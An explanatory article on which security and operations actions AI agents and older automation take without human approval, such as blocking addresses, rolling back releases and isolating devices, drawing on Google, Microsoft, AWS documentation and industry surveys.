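# Security and operations tasks that AI agents already carry out alone: blocking suspicious addresses, rolling back failed releases

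## What does it mean to let an agent block an address or roll back a release?

An AI agent is software that gathers evidence, chooses an action and carries it out through other programs. Today, a language model usually makes the choice. Some companies that run websites, cloud services and office networks now let such agents make a few small changes to live systems without asking a person first. An agent may refuse network traffic from an address that looks hostile (an automatic block), cut a suspect laptop off from the office network (containment), or return a service to an earlier version of its software that worked (a rollback). Staff on night duty do the same things by hand, and simpler programs have done some of them for more than twenty years.

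A security operations centre (SOC) deals with attacks. According to *Build an SOC*, guidance from the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL), the team collects logs, which are records of what happens on programs and devices, and searches them for anomalies. *To SOC or not to SOC*, a 2023 post by David S for the British counterpart, lists the usual staff: analysts who sort through alerts, engineers who maintain the tools, some managers, and in some centres people who study the attackers. The SOC is often separate from the team that runs the services, so that people don't monitor the logs of systems they manage.

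Site reliability engineers handle broken services. The *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on the discipline traces it to the idea of having a software engineer design the operations team. Such a team writes programs to do what system administrators did by hand, and Google caps manual tasks at 50% of these engineers' work.

Both teams work from alerts. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines an alert as a notification meant for a human to read. The *Introduction* uses the word more narrowly, for cases where someone must act immediately. A problem that can wait a few days becomes a ticket, and everything else goes into a log that people read only when they have a reason to. On this view, a problem that software can fix by itself should not wake anyone, which is much of the appeal of delegating the fix.

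### Thousands of failed passwords

Suppose a login service receives several thousand wrong passwords within a few minutes, all from one IP address, the number that identifies a device or connection on the internet. Every packet of data carries its sender's address so that the recipient can reply, though the address reveals little about who the sender is. Here the sender is probably a program guessing passwords, and the obvious response is to stop accepting traffic from that address.

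This takes no AI. Fail2ban, a free program that first appeared in 2004, does it with a fixed rule. Fail2Ban's *jail.conf*, the manual page for its settings, shows how the rule works. The program watches the service's log file, compares new lines with text patterns that describe a failed login, and extracts the address from each match. An administrator sets three values:

- *maxretry*, the number of failures that triggers a ban
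- *findtime*, the period over which failures count
- *bantime*, how long the ban lasts

The program bans an address once it has reached *maxretry* failures within a period of length *findtime*. It then runs a command that typically tells the firewall to drop packets from that address, and runs another to lift the ban after *bantime*. The administrator can also list addresses that the program must never ban.

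DigitalOcean gives ten minutes as the default for both the counting period and the ban. With a limit of, say, five failures, an attacker who was making thousands of guesses in a few minutes is limited to about 30 an hour. HPC Wiki's *Fail2ban (Admin Guide)* notes that the ban can also grow longer with each repeat offense from the same address.

The rule depends only on the count. An attacker who spreads the guesses over a thousand addresses, four from each, never reaches the limit of five. The program also blocks the address of a legitimate user who keeps typing an old password.

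### A release that doubles the error rate

In the other example, which involves no attacker, an online shop deploys a new release at two in the afternoon, putting a new version of its software into service. By ten past two, the share of customers' requests that end in an error has risen from 1% to 2%.

The new version is the likely cause. Google's reliability engineers reported in the *Introduction* that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a live system. The standard first response is a rollback. The shop returns to the version that was running at lunchtime, and its programmers look for the bug once customers are no longer waiting.

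Rollback was also automatic well before language models. According to the same chapter, Google wanted software to release changes gradually, detect problems quickly, and roll changes back safely. It argues that removing people from the process makes releases faster and safer, because people get tired and stop paying attention to highly repetitive work. A common arrangement is the canary release, in which a small share of machines or users gets the new version first and software compares how well it runs there with how the old version runs for the rest.

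Still, a doubled error rate just after a release doesn't prove that the release caused it. The shop's payment provider may have failed at five past two. In that case, a rollback would remove the new version without fixing the errors.

### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive is a harmless address, user or release that the software judged to be bad. A false negative is a real problem that it missed. Two ratios summarise how often each happens. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines them for alerts: precision is the proportion of detected events that were significant, and recall is the proportion of significant events that the system detected. For a system that acts, the definitions carry over directly:

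- precision = correct actions ÷ all actions taken
- recall = correct actions ÷ all cases that needed action

Suppose an agent blocks 200 addresses in a month and 190 of them belong to attackers. Its precision is 95%, and the other ten blocks are false positives. If 380 attacking addresses were active that month, its recall is 50%. Improving one ratio usually lowers the other. For example, raising Fail2ban's limit from five failed logins to fifty would spare most forgetful users but also let through more attackers who guess slowly.

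How much harm a false positive does depends on what the system does with its judgement. If it only raises alerts, a false positive wastes an analyst's time, and large numbers of them cause what the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) calls alert fatigue, in which analysts grow numb and miss real attacks. If the system also acts, the mistake reaches users. The same guidance warns that a badly configured platform can mistake normal behaviour for an incident and isolate it, which disrupts the service. A missed case is less harmful in one respect, at least where staff are still watching, since it may reach them as it did before the system was introduced. That is a reason to demand high precision from a system that acts alone and to accept modest recall.

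### Rules, detectors, playbooks and agents

People use the word "automation" for at least four mechanisms, and they differ in how much a person has decided in advance.

With a fixed rule such as Fail2ban's, a person makes every decision in advance. The same log lines always produce the same ban, so anyone who reads the settings can predict it.

A statistical detector replaces the hand-set limit with an estimate of what is normal. *AI in SRE*, a Google blog post by Malesevic and Heiser from May 2026, explains that no single threshold suits all customers when they use a product in very different ways. Google therefore feeds its monitoring signals to a model that looks for departures from regular behaviour. In the shop's case, a detector might compare the 2% error rate with the usual rate for a Friday afternoon instead of a limit someone set last year.

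A detector only reports that something is unusual, though, and someone else has to fix it. Unusual activity may also be harmless. *AI in SRE*, the white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues that accompanies the blog post, notes that a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can easily look like a failure.

A scripted playbook adds the remedy. In security, playbooks run on a SOAR platform (the letters stand for security orchestration, automation and response), which often takes its input from a second system that collects and analyses logs. The Australian Signals Directorate describes playbooks as predefined, with set actions for specific events, and gives quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as examples. For the login attack, a playbook might check the address against a list of known attackers, block it, reset the password of any account that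 it managed to enter, and open a ticket. That is more than Fail2ban does, but somebody still wrote every branch beforehand, and a case that fits no branch goes to a person. (Google's engineers use "playbook" for something else, a written guide for the human on call. In the 2016 book Google put the benefit of having one at roughly a threefold improvement in repair time over improvising.)

An agent investigates before choosing an action. If it receives the shop's alert, it reads the error messages, the record of recent deployments, a map of service dependencies, and notes from similar incidents. If the errors occur only on machines with the new version, it rolls back the release. If they all come from the payment step, on machines with either version, a rollback won't help, and the agent may move payments to a second provider or call an engineer. In the login example, an agent might find that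 the address is the gateway of a company branch office, where one program is still using a password that changed that morning. Fail2ban would have blocked the branch unless an administrator had exempted it.

An agent can draw on more kinds of evidence than the older mechanisms can. Google runs read-only agents that query monitoring data, logs, change records and dependency maps in parallel, typically within about two minutes of an alert, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Language models can also read text that earlier automation could not process in time, such as support tickets and forum posts, which Google uses to find outages that its metrics miss.

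The agent can also choose between remedies and give reasons. The white paper requires agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, why they chose an action and how confident they were. Malesevic and Heiser want agents to record the options they rejected as well. Such a log is useful mainly because an engineer can check it, for example by looking for an error message the agent cited. But a language model wrote the explanation, and its fluency is not evidence that the action was right.

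The drawback of this flexibility is that the same evidence may not lead to the same action twice. Malesevic and Heiser acknowledge that today's AI-based systems are "not always deterministic". They also say that conventional software does not need replacing where it already automates a process well. That seems right for the plain version of the login attack, because counting to five is predictable and takes little compute, and a language model would add little.

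### From rules to agents

Security officers once read through records by hand to find failed logins, until pattern-matching programs took over. NIST (2007), the US standards agency, described software that detects and stops intrusions as essential to the security of nearly every organisation. By 2016 Google was recommending automatic rollback as good practice. The Australian guidance of 2025 treats scripted responses as an established product category, but says they do not replace human responders and usually don't suit organisations without an experienced security team.

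Machines were changing live systems without a person's approval long before 2026. Some of them now also use the evidence to decide for themselves which action to take.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out a scale for this, from L0 to L4. It divides incident handling into five functions and specifies whether software or a person performs each.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval | Carrying out the change | Directing a multi-step response |
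|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The white paper is slightly inconsistent about L0. In its table, software does the monitoring, but in its text, people do everything. The discrepancy matters little because the levels relevant to delegation are higher.

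At L0, an engineer at the shop gets the alert and works out the cause. At L1, the agent names the new release as the likely cause, and the engineer rolls it back. At L2, the agent prepares the rollback and waits for the engineer to approve it. At L3, it rolls back the release on its own and, in many cases, notifies the engineer. At L4, it would also notice that the errors had continued, try another fix, and keep working on the incident until the shop was working normally again.

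Even at L1, where people still make every change, AI can speed up mitigation. Google compared incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause and found that the hypothesis cut the average time to mitigate by 10%.

Moving to L1 mostly requires that the tools exist and that people use them. L2 requires a safe way to carry out actions and confidence that the system proposes the correct ones. L4 requires an agent that can manage a long, unfamiliar incident from start to finish.

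Letting an agent block an address or roll back a release without asking means going from L2 to L3, which the white paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues describes as "a critical step". The agent may do the same work at both levels, but at L2 an engineer looks at each proposal before it takes effect, so a bad one that the engineer catches wastes only a minute of their time. At L3 a bad decision affects customers directly. The white paper therefore calls for demonstrated high precision and strong technical safeguards, and it limits L3 to bounded actions in well-defined scenarios.

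Fail2ban has banned addresses without approval at the moment of action since 2004, but this doesn't put it at L3, because its administrator approved every ban in advance by choosing the three values. With an agent, a person approves a list of actions and the circumstances in which the agent may use them, and the agent decides by itself which action a particular body of evidence calls for. Nobody can predict that decision by reading the settings, so trust in the agent has to rest mostly on its record and on limits to the damage it can do.

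An organisation can also grant L3 for some kinds of cases but not others. Google's incident-response agent, AI Operator, acts alone on minor incidents but waits for an engineer's approval on critical operations. Google uses L2 both as a trial period in which engineers learn whether the safeguards work and as the level to which a request drops back when a safety check fails.

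## Which tasks do organisations let agents carry out without asking first?

Besides blocking addresses, isolating devices and rolling back releases, organisations delegate a few other small jobs. A security team's agent may suspend an account, end a login session or close an obviously false alert. An operations team's agent may restart a service or shift traffic away from failing machines.

Whether an agent has to ask first depends more on the product and how the customer has set it up than on the action. Three operations agents show how much this varies. Google runs AI Operator on its own services. Microsoft sells Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent to its Azure cloud customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, for similar work.

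| Action | Who permits it | Does a person approve each case? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Security team or server administrator | Not with a fixed rule such as Fail2ban's; otherwise depends on the playbook | Lift the ban or let it expire |
| Isolate a device | Security team | Not with Microsoft's attack disruption; otherwise depends on the playbook | Reconnect the device |
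| Suspend an account or end a session | Security team | Same as for a device | Reactivate the account; the user logs in again |
| Close an obvious false alert | Security team | Depends on the team's settings | Reopen the alert, if someone notices |
| Restart a service | Operations team | Azure: only in Review mode. AWS: yes, as for every change | No undo; wait for the service to come back |
| Shift traffic | Operations team | Google: yes for critical operations, no for minor incidents | Send the traffic back |
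| Roll back a release | Operations team | Azure: only in Review mode. AWS: yes, as for every change | Deploy the newer version again |

The security rows are less specific because each team writes its own playbooks and decides whether they pause for an analyst. The attack disruption feature in Microsoft's Defender security suite contains devices and suspends accounts without waiting for an analyst.

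Closing a false alert changes nothing on a live system, and no customer notices a mistake. This makes the task look like the safest one, but it also makes mistakes hard to find. If the agent closes a real alert by mistake, the attacker carries on and nobody complains, as a user soon would if the agent wrongly suspended their account.

### Google's AI Operator

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Operator as the first responder to alerts from Google's live systems. It works in a loop:

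1. It reads the alert and runs several investigations in parallel, for example on logs, the state of the system and related jobs.
2. It forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them, guided by examples of how experts investigated similar incidents.
3. It chooses a mitigation. For critical operations, it waits for an engineer to accept the suggestion. For minor incidents, it goes ahead.
4. It waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, it stops. If not, it investigates again and looks for another mitigation.

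The agent hands the incident to an engineer immediately if it can't find the cause or the case falls outside its safe operating limits. It also posts its whole investigation to Google's incident tool, so the engineer doesn't have to start from nothing. The engineer on call can comment on any step and redirect the agent while it works.

Trying a second fix after the first fails is a feature of L4 on Google's scale. Papapanagiotou and colleagues nevertheless place AI Operator at L2 and L3, so the levels are probably best treated as rough labels.

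Google doesn't define "critical" or "minor", and it applies one word to operations and the other to incidents. A minor incident can need a risky fix. Google gives the example of draining a cell, which means taking a group of machines out of the pool that receives traffic. The risk may be low on an ordinary day, but it is high when the region is at its busiest. Google therefore has a separate safety program check each action, and that program can send a request back to an engineer for approval.

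AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, though Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say how many it handled without approval. It is meant to take over routine problems, such as a local capacity shortage or a task that fails in a familiar, temporary way.

### What Azure SRE Agent does by default

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes that customers can choose between. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards.

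The defaults are confusing. New agents start in Review mode, but customers also set a mode for each response plan (the instructions for handling a type of incident) and each scheduled task, and that mode defaults to Autonomous. The agent's own setting applies only where a plan or task has none. So if a customer creates a response plan without changing its mode, the plan won't ask for approval, even if the agent is in Review mode.

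According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a new agent can only read data until the customer assigns it a role that lets it make changes. Microsoft's *Run modes* adds that an agent without the necessary permission asks for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode.

The initial combination is therefore safe, but a single change can make it unsafe. If a customer gives the agent write access so that it can carry out fixes that engineers have approved, any response plan still on its default setting can use the same access without approval.

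The access can also be very broad. The agent can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool. Microsoft's examples include restarting an application, resizing a virtual machine and granting someone an access role. The agent can't run delete commands or any commands for Key Vault, where customers store passwords and keys, and it can't modify resources that a customer has locked as read-only. Otherwise, its access depends on the role that the customer assigns. Microsoft suggests starting with a single resource and granting access to a whole subscription only for development and testing.

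Even in Review mode, the Approve button appears only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and posts to chat channels without approval unless the customer adds a separate rule for those tools.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for security alerts and for incidents on live systems, and Autonomous mode for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. It advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous mode for the types of case they always approve. This advice is sensible if engineers read the proposals before approving them, but an engineer who clicks Approve out of habit produces the same unbroken run of approvals.

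One of Microsoft's examples shows why customers might want to switch out of Review mode. At 3:47 in the morning, an alert goes off for high memory use on a live service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, that nobody has deployed anything recently, and that a restart solved a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart, after which memory use falls to 42%. Microsoft describes this as work the agent does "while you sleep", but because the example is set in Review mode, somebody has to be awake to click Approve before the restart can happen.

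Microsoft has also published an example of an agent that rolls back a release without approval. When a new version goes into service, the agent compares its response time with a stored baseline. If the new version is more than 20% slower, the agent rolls it back and opens an issue for the programmers. If the new version is healthy, the agent posts a confirmation to the team's chat. Because the threshold is fixed, a short script could make the rollback decision just as well.

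Microsoft's more recent additions limit what the agent can do alone. Posts in its *azure sre agent* collection from the Ignite 2026 conference describe a version inside Grafana, a monitoring dashboard tool, that can act with the user's approval. Another version, for applications on Azure Container Apps, asks permission before it reads anything and never changes the customer's resources.

### AWS asks every time

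AWS introduced this later and is stricter. According to AWS's *What's new*, its agent gained the ability to change customers' systems on 25 August 2026, and the feature is off by default. If a customer turns it on, the agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it will affect and the steps for reversing it. AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve".

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature the week it came out. Takayama first broke a demonstration system by deleting a firewall rule that let traffic reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a repair plan but couldn't carry it out, because the operation it needed was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In a second test, of a faulty network route, the agent asked for approval, added the route and got the application working again.

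People must carry out some operations themselves because the agent can't, even with an operator's approval. According to the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the agent can't delete resources or change the limits on its own permissions. It also can't pass a role to another service, since that could indirectly give it more access.

AWS nonetheless advertises an "autonomous on-call engineer". "Autonomous" here refers to the investigation, which starts by itself when an alert arrives. The customers AWS quotes on handling incidents also describe investigations. Western Governors University, a US online university, reported that the agent traced a disruption to a faulty configuration and that staff resolved it in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. An engineer at United Airlines said his team now has answers ready instead of starting a conference call at three in the morning.

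The university's figure comes from a vendor's success story about one incident, but broader data from Google support the same conclusion. Google's Investigation Dashboards gather evidence and leave the decision to an engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the dashboards cut the average time to mitigation by roughly 44% for the incidents they cover. An organisation can therefore save a lot of time without delegating any actions.

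*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses have a person review agents' critical decisions, and that many users feel waiting for this approval defeats the purpose of automation. On 1 December 2026 AWS responded with a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within rules its owner has set. Such a proof can establish, for example, that an agent will never touch the payments database, but not that rolling back a release is the right response to a particular set of errors.

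### How many security teams allow it?

Three recent surveys are relevant to this question, all about security work. None measures how often operations teams let an agent restart a service or roll back a release on its own.

The most direct question appears in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Darktrace sells AI that isolates and stops attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In October and November 2025, with the research firm AimPoint Group, Darktrace surveyed 1,540 security professionals in 14 countries, most of them in leadership roles. It asked about the level of AI autonomy in their SOC today:

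- 14% chose "AI can act independently, including taking some remediation actions"
- 70% said that AI can act with human approval
- 13% said that AI only recommends
- 3% said that AI plays no role in decisions, or were not sure

The answers vary by job. Among chief information security officers (CISOs), 18% said that AI can act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts and 9% of security architects. The gap between CISOs and analysts is wider for the answer that AI just makes recommendations, which 5% of CISOs and 27% of analysts gave. Darktrace suspects that leaders believe they have deployed more advanced technology than they have.

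That probably deserves some weight, since analysts would be the ones clicking Approve. But there are other possible explanations. The two groups may work for different organisations, and analysts might never learn about automatic blocks that work, because those blocks create no task for them.

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, ran the other two surveys. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 IT and security professionals and a separate group of 57 senior leaders. Backslash, a security company, sponsored the report, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for security operations. All 536 professionals came from organisations that already use AI or plan to, so the sample leaves out organisations that have decided against it.

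Of these respondents, 39% use AI for automated incident response, but this may not mean they delegate more than Darktrace found. Asked "How would you characterize your AI deployment maturity?", only 7% of those already using AI (about 5% of the whole sample) chose "fully autonomous", described in the survey as AI operating with very little oversight.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. Horizon3.ai, a company that sells security testing, distributes the report. Of those surveyed, 36% said AI or machine learning is a defined part of their security operations centre's work, and another 43% said they use such tools outside any defined workflow. The rest said that their organisation prohibits the tools or that they didn't know.

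| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | Use "agentic AI" in their security tools | 67% |
| Darktrace | AI can act independently in some cases | 14% |
| SANS AI Survey | Use AI for automated incident response | 39% |
| SANS AI Survey | Call their deployment fully autonomous | 7% of AI users |
| SANS SOC Survey | AI or ML is a defined part of operations | 36% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. "Automated incident response" could mean that an agent isolates laptops by itself, or that it drafts a plan and waits for approval. Organisations that use agents also don't necessarily let them act alone. In Darktrace's survey, at least 53% of respondents use what they call agentic AI but do not let AI act independently.

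Respondents may also count different things as AI. A team whose SOAR platform blocks listed addresses with a script might well report that AI responds to its incidents, particularly if the vendor markets the platform as AI. Darktrace concedes that some respondents may have misidentified the types of AI they use. It notes that executives and managers report above-average adoption of every type, perhaps because they are more susceptible to vendors' hype. None of the surveys checked the answers against the software's settings.

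Bromiley, like Darktrace, found a difference between leaders and staff. Asked the same question, 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. A survey that mostly reaches leaders, as Darktrace's did, will probably overstate how much organisations are doing.

A fair guess is that about one in ten security teams let something they called AI act alone in some cases at the end of 2025. The share using agents built on language models, as opposed to scripts and detectors, was presumably smaller. That share may have grown since, given how much the products changed during 2026.

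The vendor's defaults will matter a good deal for most teams. In Crowley's survey, 38% of respondents said they use vendors' AI products without customising them.

### Which decisions do practitioners trust AI with?

The SANS AI Survey also asked, "How confident are you in AI-generated security decisions without human interaction", and had respondents tick every domain that applied. The results were:

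- threat classification, 49%
- deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, 40%
- sorting alerts, 37%
- incident response, 37%
- confirming that a threat is real, 30%
- spotting anomalous behaviour, 29%

Bromiley interprets these as the tasks people would let AI do without review, which goes a little beyond the question about confidence. The highest figure is for classifying threats, which isn't an action on a live system, so it is weak evidence about blocking or isolating anything.

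He explained the pattern to the trade publication Help Net Security in *The best defense against AI attacks*, saying that the tools are good at structured problems and weak at novel ones that depend on context. He advises people to check AI's output more carefully the more harm a mistake would do.

More people trust AI to respond to incidents than to confirm threats, which is odd because an agent that isolates a laptop has in effect decided that the threat is real. Perhaps respondents had minor, reversible responses in mind, or perhaps they ticked boxes without comparing them.

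Darktrace's survey is similarly puzzling, since 74% of respondents said they are limiting how far AI can act in their SOC until its outputs are easier to explain, yet 89% said they already have good visibility into its reasoning. Darktrace takes this to mean that people are waiting for better explanations. It could also mean that respondents tend to agree with any survey statement.

In the SANS AI Survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when using AI to detect or respond to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. The most common complaints were false positives, trouble recognising new kinds of threat, and confident but wrong answers. Wider use, rather than worse AI, may explain the increase. Active use rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, and Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor whom Bromiley quotes, thinks teams are finally using AI enough to see its faults.

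In the same survey, about two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had given their team misleading advice at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. These counts are hard to judge without knowing how much advice the tools gave, since 20 mistakes in 50 cases would rule out any delegation, but 20 in 50,000 might be a lower error rate than the analysts' own.

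Precision and recall would show whether an agent is accurate enough to act without approval, but only 37% of practitioners told SANS that they track precision, and only 25% that they track recall. Most of these teams therefore have no figure of their own to consult when deciding whether to turn on Autonomous mode in a vendor's settings.

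## How does an automatic block work, and whom does it hit by mistake?

Fail2ban decides whether to ban an address in one step, by counting failed logins. Systems that weigh several kinds of evidence need extra steps, most of which exist to avoid blocking harmless users. The sequence is much the same whether a playbook, a statistical detector or a language model makes the decision.

### From the first signal to release

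Suppose again that thousands of wrong passwords arrive at a login service from one address. A careful system would handle them roughly as follows:

1. It collects signals about the address, such as how many logins have failed, how many accounts the sender has tried, and whether the address appears on a blocklist (a list of addresses known for attacks or spam).
2. It combines the signals into a score, an estimate of how likely the sender is to be hostile.
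3. If the score is high enough, it looks for the address in a list of those it must never block.
4. If the address isn't there, it picks the mildest measure likely to stop the attack. A challenge makes the sender solve a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for programs, and a rate limit slows the sender down. A block is the last resort.
5. It sets a time at which the measure ends.
6. It logs the evidence, the score, the measure and the expiry time.
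7. An analyst reviews the log and lifts the measure early if it was a mistake.

How high the score has to be depends on how the cost of a wrong block compares with that of a missed attack.

Password guessing rarely calls for a full block. A limit of one attempt a minute defeats a program that needs many thousands of guesses, while an employee who mistyped a password hardly notices it. A flood of junk traffic is more likely to need a full block, because even sending a puzzle in reply uses up some of the capacity that the attacker wants to exhaust. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) advises operators to block every address listed for flooding attacks, even though some legitimate users will suffer. For spam it suggests greylisting, in which a mail server turns a message away at first and accepts it on a later attempt.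 This stops many spam programs because they don't try again, as ordinary mail servers do.

A blocklist is safest as one signal among several, but 59% of the 65 network operators whom Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed used blocklists to block traffic directly. Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu warn in *BLAG* that such lists can contain stale or misclassified entries. One use they propose is picking out traffic for closer inspection.

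The never-block list protects addresses that a company must not block or that only look hostile. According to Alert Logic's *Exclusions*, customers should consider listing the public addresses of their own data centres, the gateways through which remote staff connect, and external scanners. These scanners probe a company's systems for weaknesses on its behalf, but they behave much like attackers, so a good detector will flag them.

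Palo Alto Networks' rules for exempting critical assets are on by default, but the lists behind them start out empty, so someone has to fill them in. Any user of the platform can edit these lists unless an administrator restricts access, which the company recommends. Without that restriction, an intruder with any user's login could exempt the machine they had broken into.

An expiry period ends a mistaken block even if nobody reviews the log. Correct blocks also go out of date, because attackers move to new addresses and the old ones pass to other people. The settings in Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* also include an expiry period for device isolations made without an administrator's approval.

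### How Microsoft Defender contains an attack

Defender's attack disruption feature performs most of these steps inside a company's network, where the target is usually a laptop or an account. It is closer to a set of statistical detectors with playbooks attached than to a general agent such as Google's AI Operator. Microsoft lists graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models among its components, but doesn't explain which decisions each is used for.

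Defender first combines signals from devices, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. It then identifies and contains the devices and accounts the attacker controls. Combining signals helps because each one alone may have an innocent explanation. An employee might log in from a new city because they are travelling, or use an unusual administrative tool because they are covering for a colleague on holiday. An innocent explanation is less likely when an account that has just opened a suspicious attachment also tries to switch off the antivirus program on a server it has never used.

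Defender can respond in several ways:

| Action | Where the restriction takes effect | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | On other devices that run Defender | Traffic to and from the suspect device |
| Contain IP address (preview) | On other devices that run Defender | Traffic from a suspect device that Defender doesn't manage |
| Contain user | On every device that runs Defender | Sign-ins and remote file access by the suspect account |
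| Disable user | In the company's account directory | Signing in with the account anywhere |
| Isolate device (preview) | On the suspect device itself | Nearly all of its network traffic |

Defender can both disable a user's account and contain the user, and the two measures fail in different circumstances. An attacker who has taken over a domain controller, one of the servers that run the directory of a company's accounts, can enable a disabled account again. Microsoft therefore sends the containment policy to every device that runs Defender, and each device enforces it independently, even against an administrator's account. A device can refuse new sign-ins, block access to its files over the network, filter the remote commands that attackers often use, and end sessions that are already open.

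Using the mildest sufficient measure also matters most on domain controllers. If Defender cut one off completely, employees across the company might be unable to log in. Early versions avoided this problem by leaving key systems alone. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, Microsoft's Tamir explained that stopping ransomware wins praise, but isolating machines by mistake disrupts a business significantly. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) describes a more selective tool that blocks only the network functions an attacker is using on a critical server and leaves the rest running. It covers domain controllers and the servers that look up names and assign addresses on the network.

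### Isolation, limited to workstations

The newest action, isolating a device, appeared as a preview in May 2026. It works only on workstations (employees' computers) that Defender manages. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation ends automatically after a set period, and an operator can end it sooner. The device stays connected to Defender throughout so analysts can investigate it remotely.

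trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a detailed post for security teams, explains how this differs from containment. When Defender contains a laptop, the laptop's neighbours refuse to talk to it. If the laptop is in a café with no other Defender devices around, that achieves nothing. An isolated laptop cuts itself off wherever it is, but it needs working Defender software to do so. If it is switched off, Defender keeps trying for three days and then gives up.

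The same post describes problems for anyone isolated by mistake. A computer that sends all its traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted connection to the office network) loses contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated, so an operator's order to release it may not arrive. Windows notifies the user of the isolation, but a Mac doesn't, so its user will probably report a broken network to a help desk that doesn't know about the isolation. trackr.live advises companies to test the release procedure before they need it, which seems wise.

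### Exceptions and undoing

Administrators can exempt accounts, groups of devices and IP addresses. Microsoft advises against this in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, because an attacker on an exempt machine won't be blocked automatically. That is generally reasonable, but a hospital may not want to risk a tablet being cut off during an operation. As a compromise, Microsoft lets customers name services that a device can still reach while isolated, so the tablet could keep its connection to patient records and lose its other connections.

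A company can set a group of devices to "Semi", a level at which Defender asks for approval before it removes suspicious files from some or all folders, but Microsoft notes that attack disruption still acts on those devices without approval. Only the level "no automated response" prevents this, and it also turns off automatic investigation. To opt out entirely, a customer has to open a support case. In the version for small businesses, the feature is built in and on by default, so some owners have probably delegated containment without knowing it.

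An operator can undo a containment by selecting the device or account on the incident page and releasing it. Microsoft warns that releasing it too early could let the attacker resume the attack, so the operator is supposed to finish the investigation first. An employee contained by mistake therefore has to wait until the investigation ends.

Other software can also undo a containment by accident. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. If Defender disables an account during an attack, the script may turn it back on.

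In addition to a log of past actions, an analyst therefore needs to know which restrictions are still in force, and Microsoft has added a preview column that shows this. Defender's event table separately records what each containment blocked. That should help analysts spot mistakes, since an employee trying to open the same spreadsheet six times looks quite different from a program trying to reach every server in the building.

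### What the 99% figure measures

According to Microsoft, Defender's containment actions have "a confidence level of 99% or higher based on real production data". Microsoft defines confidence as the detectors' precision. New detectors first run in an audit mode, and Microsoft gradually deploys the ones that meet its requirements.

trackr.live treats the number as a design target and points out that Microsoft has published no false-positive rate for the wider deployment. This may be slightly harsh, as Microsoft does claim to measure precision on customers' real data. But outsiders can't check the result, and Microsoft decides which detections count as correct. It does so with a mixture of expert judgement, correlated signals and the output of machine learning models. If those models share a blind spot with the detector, some wrong containments will go down as right ones.

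The figure also leaves out recall and the number of people the errors affect. Defender could reach 99% precision while missing most attacks. At that precision, 1,000 containments include about ten mistakes, and 100,000 include about 1,000.

### Four published incidents

Microsoft described two early cases in October 2023. In June of that year, attackers broke into an industrial engineering company on a Sunday evening, when few analysts were likely to be at work. They scanned the network, tried to disable security software and moved between servers, which set off many alerts. About half an hour after they started, they tried to encrypt the company's files from a machine that didn't run Defender. By then Defender had identified the account they were using as compromised, and the devices running Defender refused the connection. The attackers tried other accounts later that day and failed again.

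The second attack hit a medical research lab at around four o'clock on a Friday morning in August 2023. The attackers reset the password of a dormant administrator account and began scanning the network within minutes. Defender contained the account before they could spread, but to remove them, analysts still had to end their sessions on two servers and disable the account in the directory.

Microsoft gives a more precise timeline for a 2026 case at QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detection engines raised alerts about one computer within the same second, at 09:23:20. At 09:25:02, Defender decided to isolate the computer. It started the playbook 14 seconds later and finished 12 seconds after that. The whole process took 128 seconds, 102 of them before the decision. An analyst who had to notice the alert, read it and click would struggle to respond as quickly.

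This time is counted from the first detection, however, and an employee had opened the malicious file up to 53 minutes earlier, at some point after 08:30. Microsoft writes that the computer was isolated before the attacker's second program could establish persistence, the ability to survive a restart. But Microsoft's timeline shows that program running at 09:23:20, and preparations for persistence before that. Isolation probably stopped the attack from going further, but the computer would still have needed a thorough cleaning.

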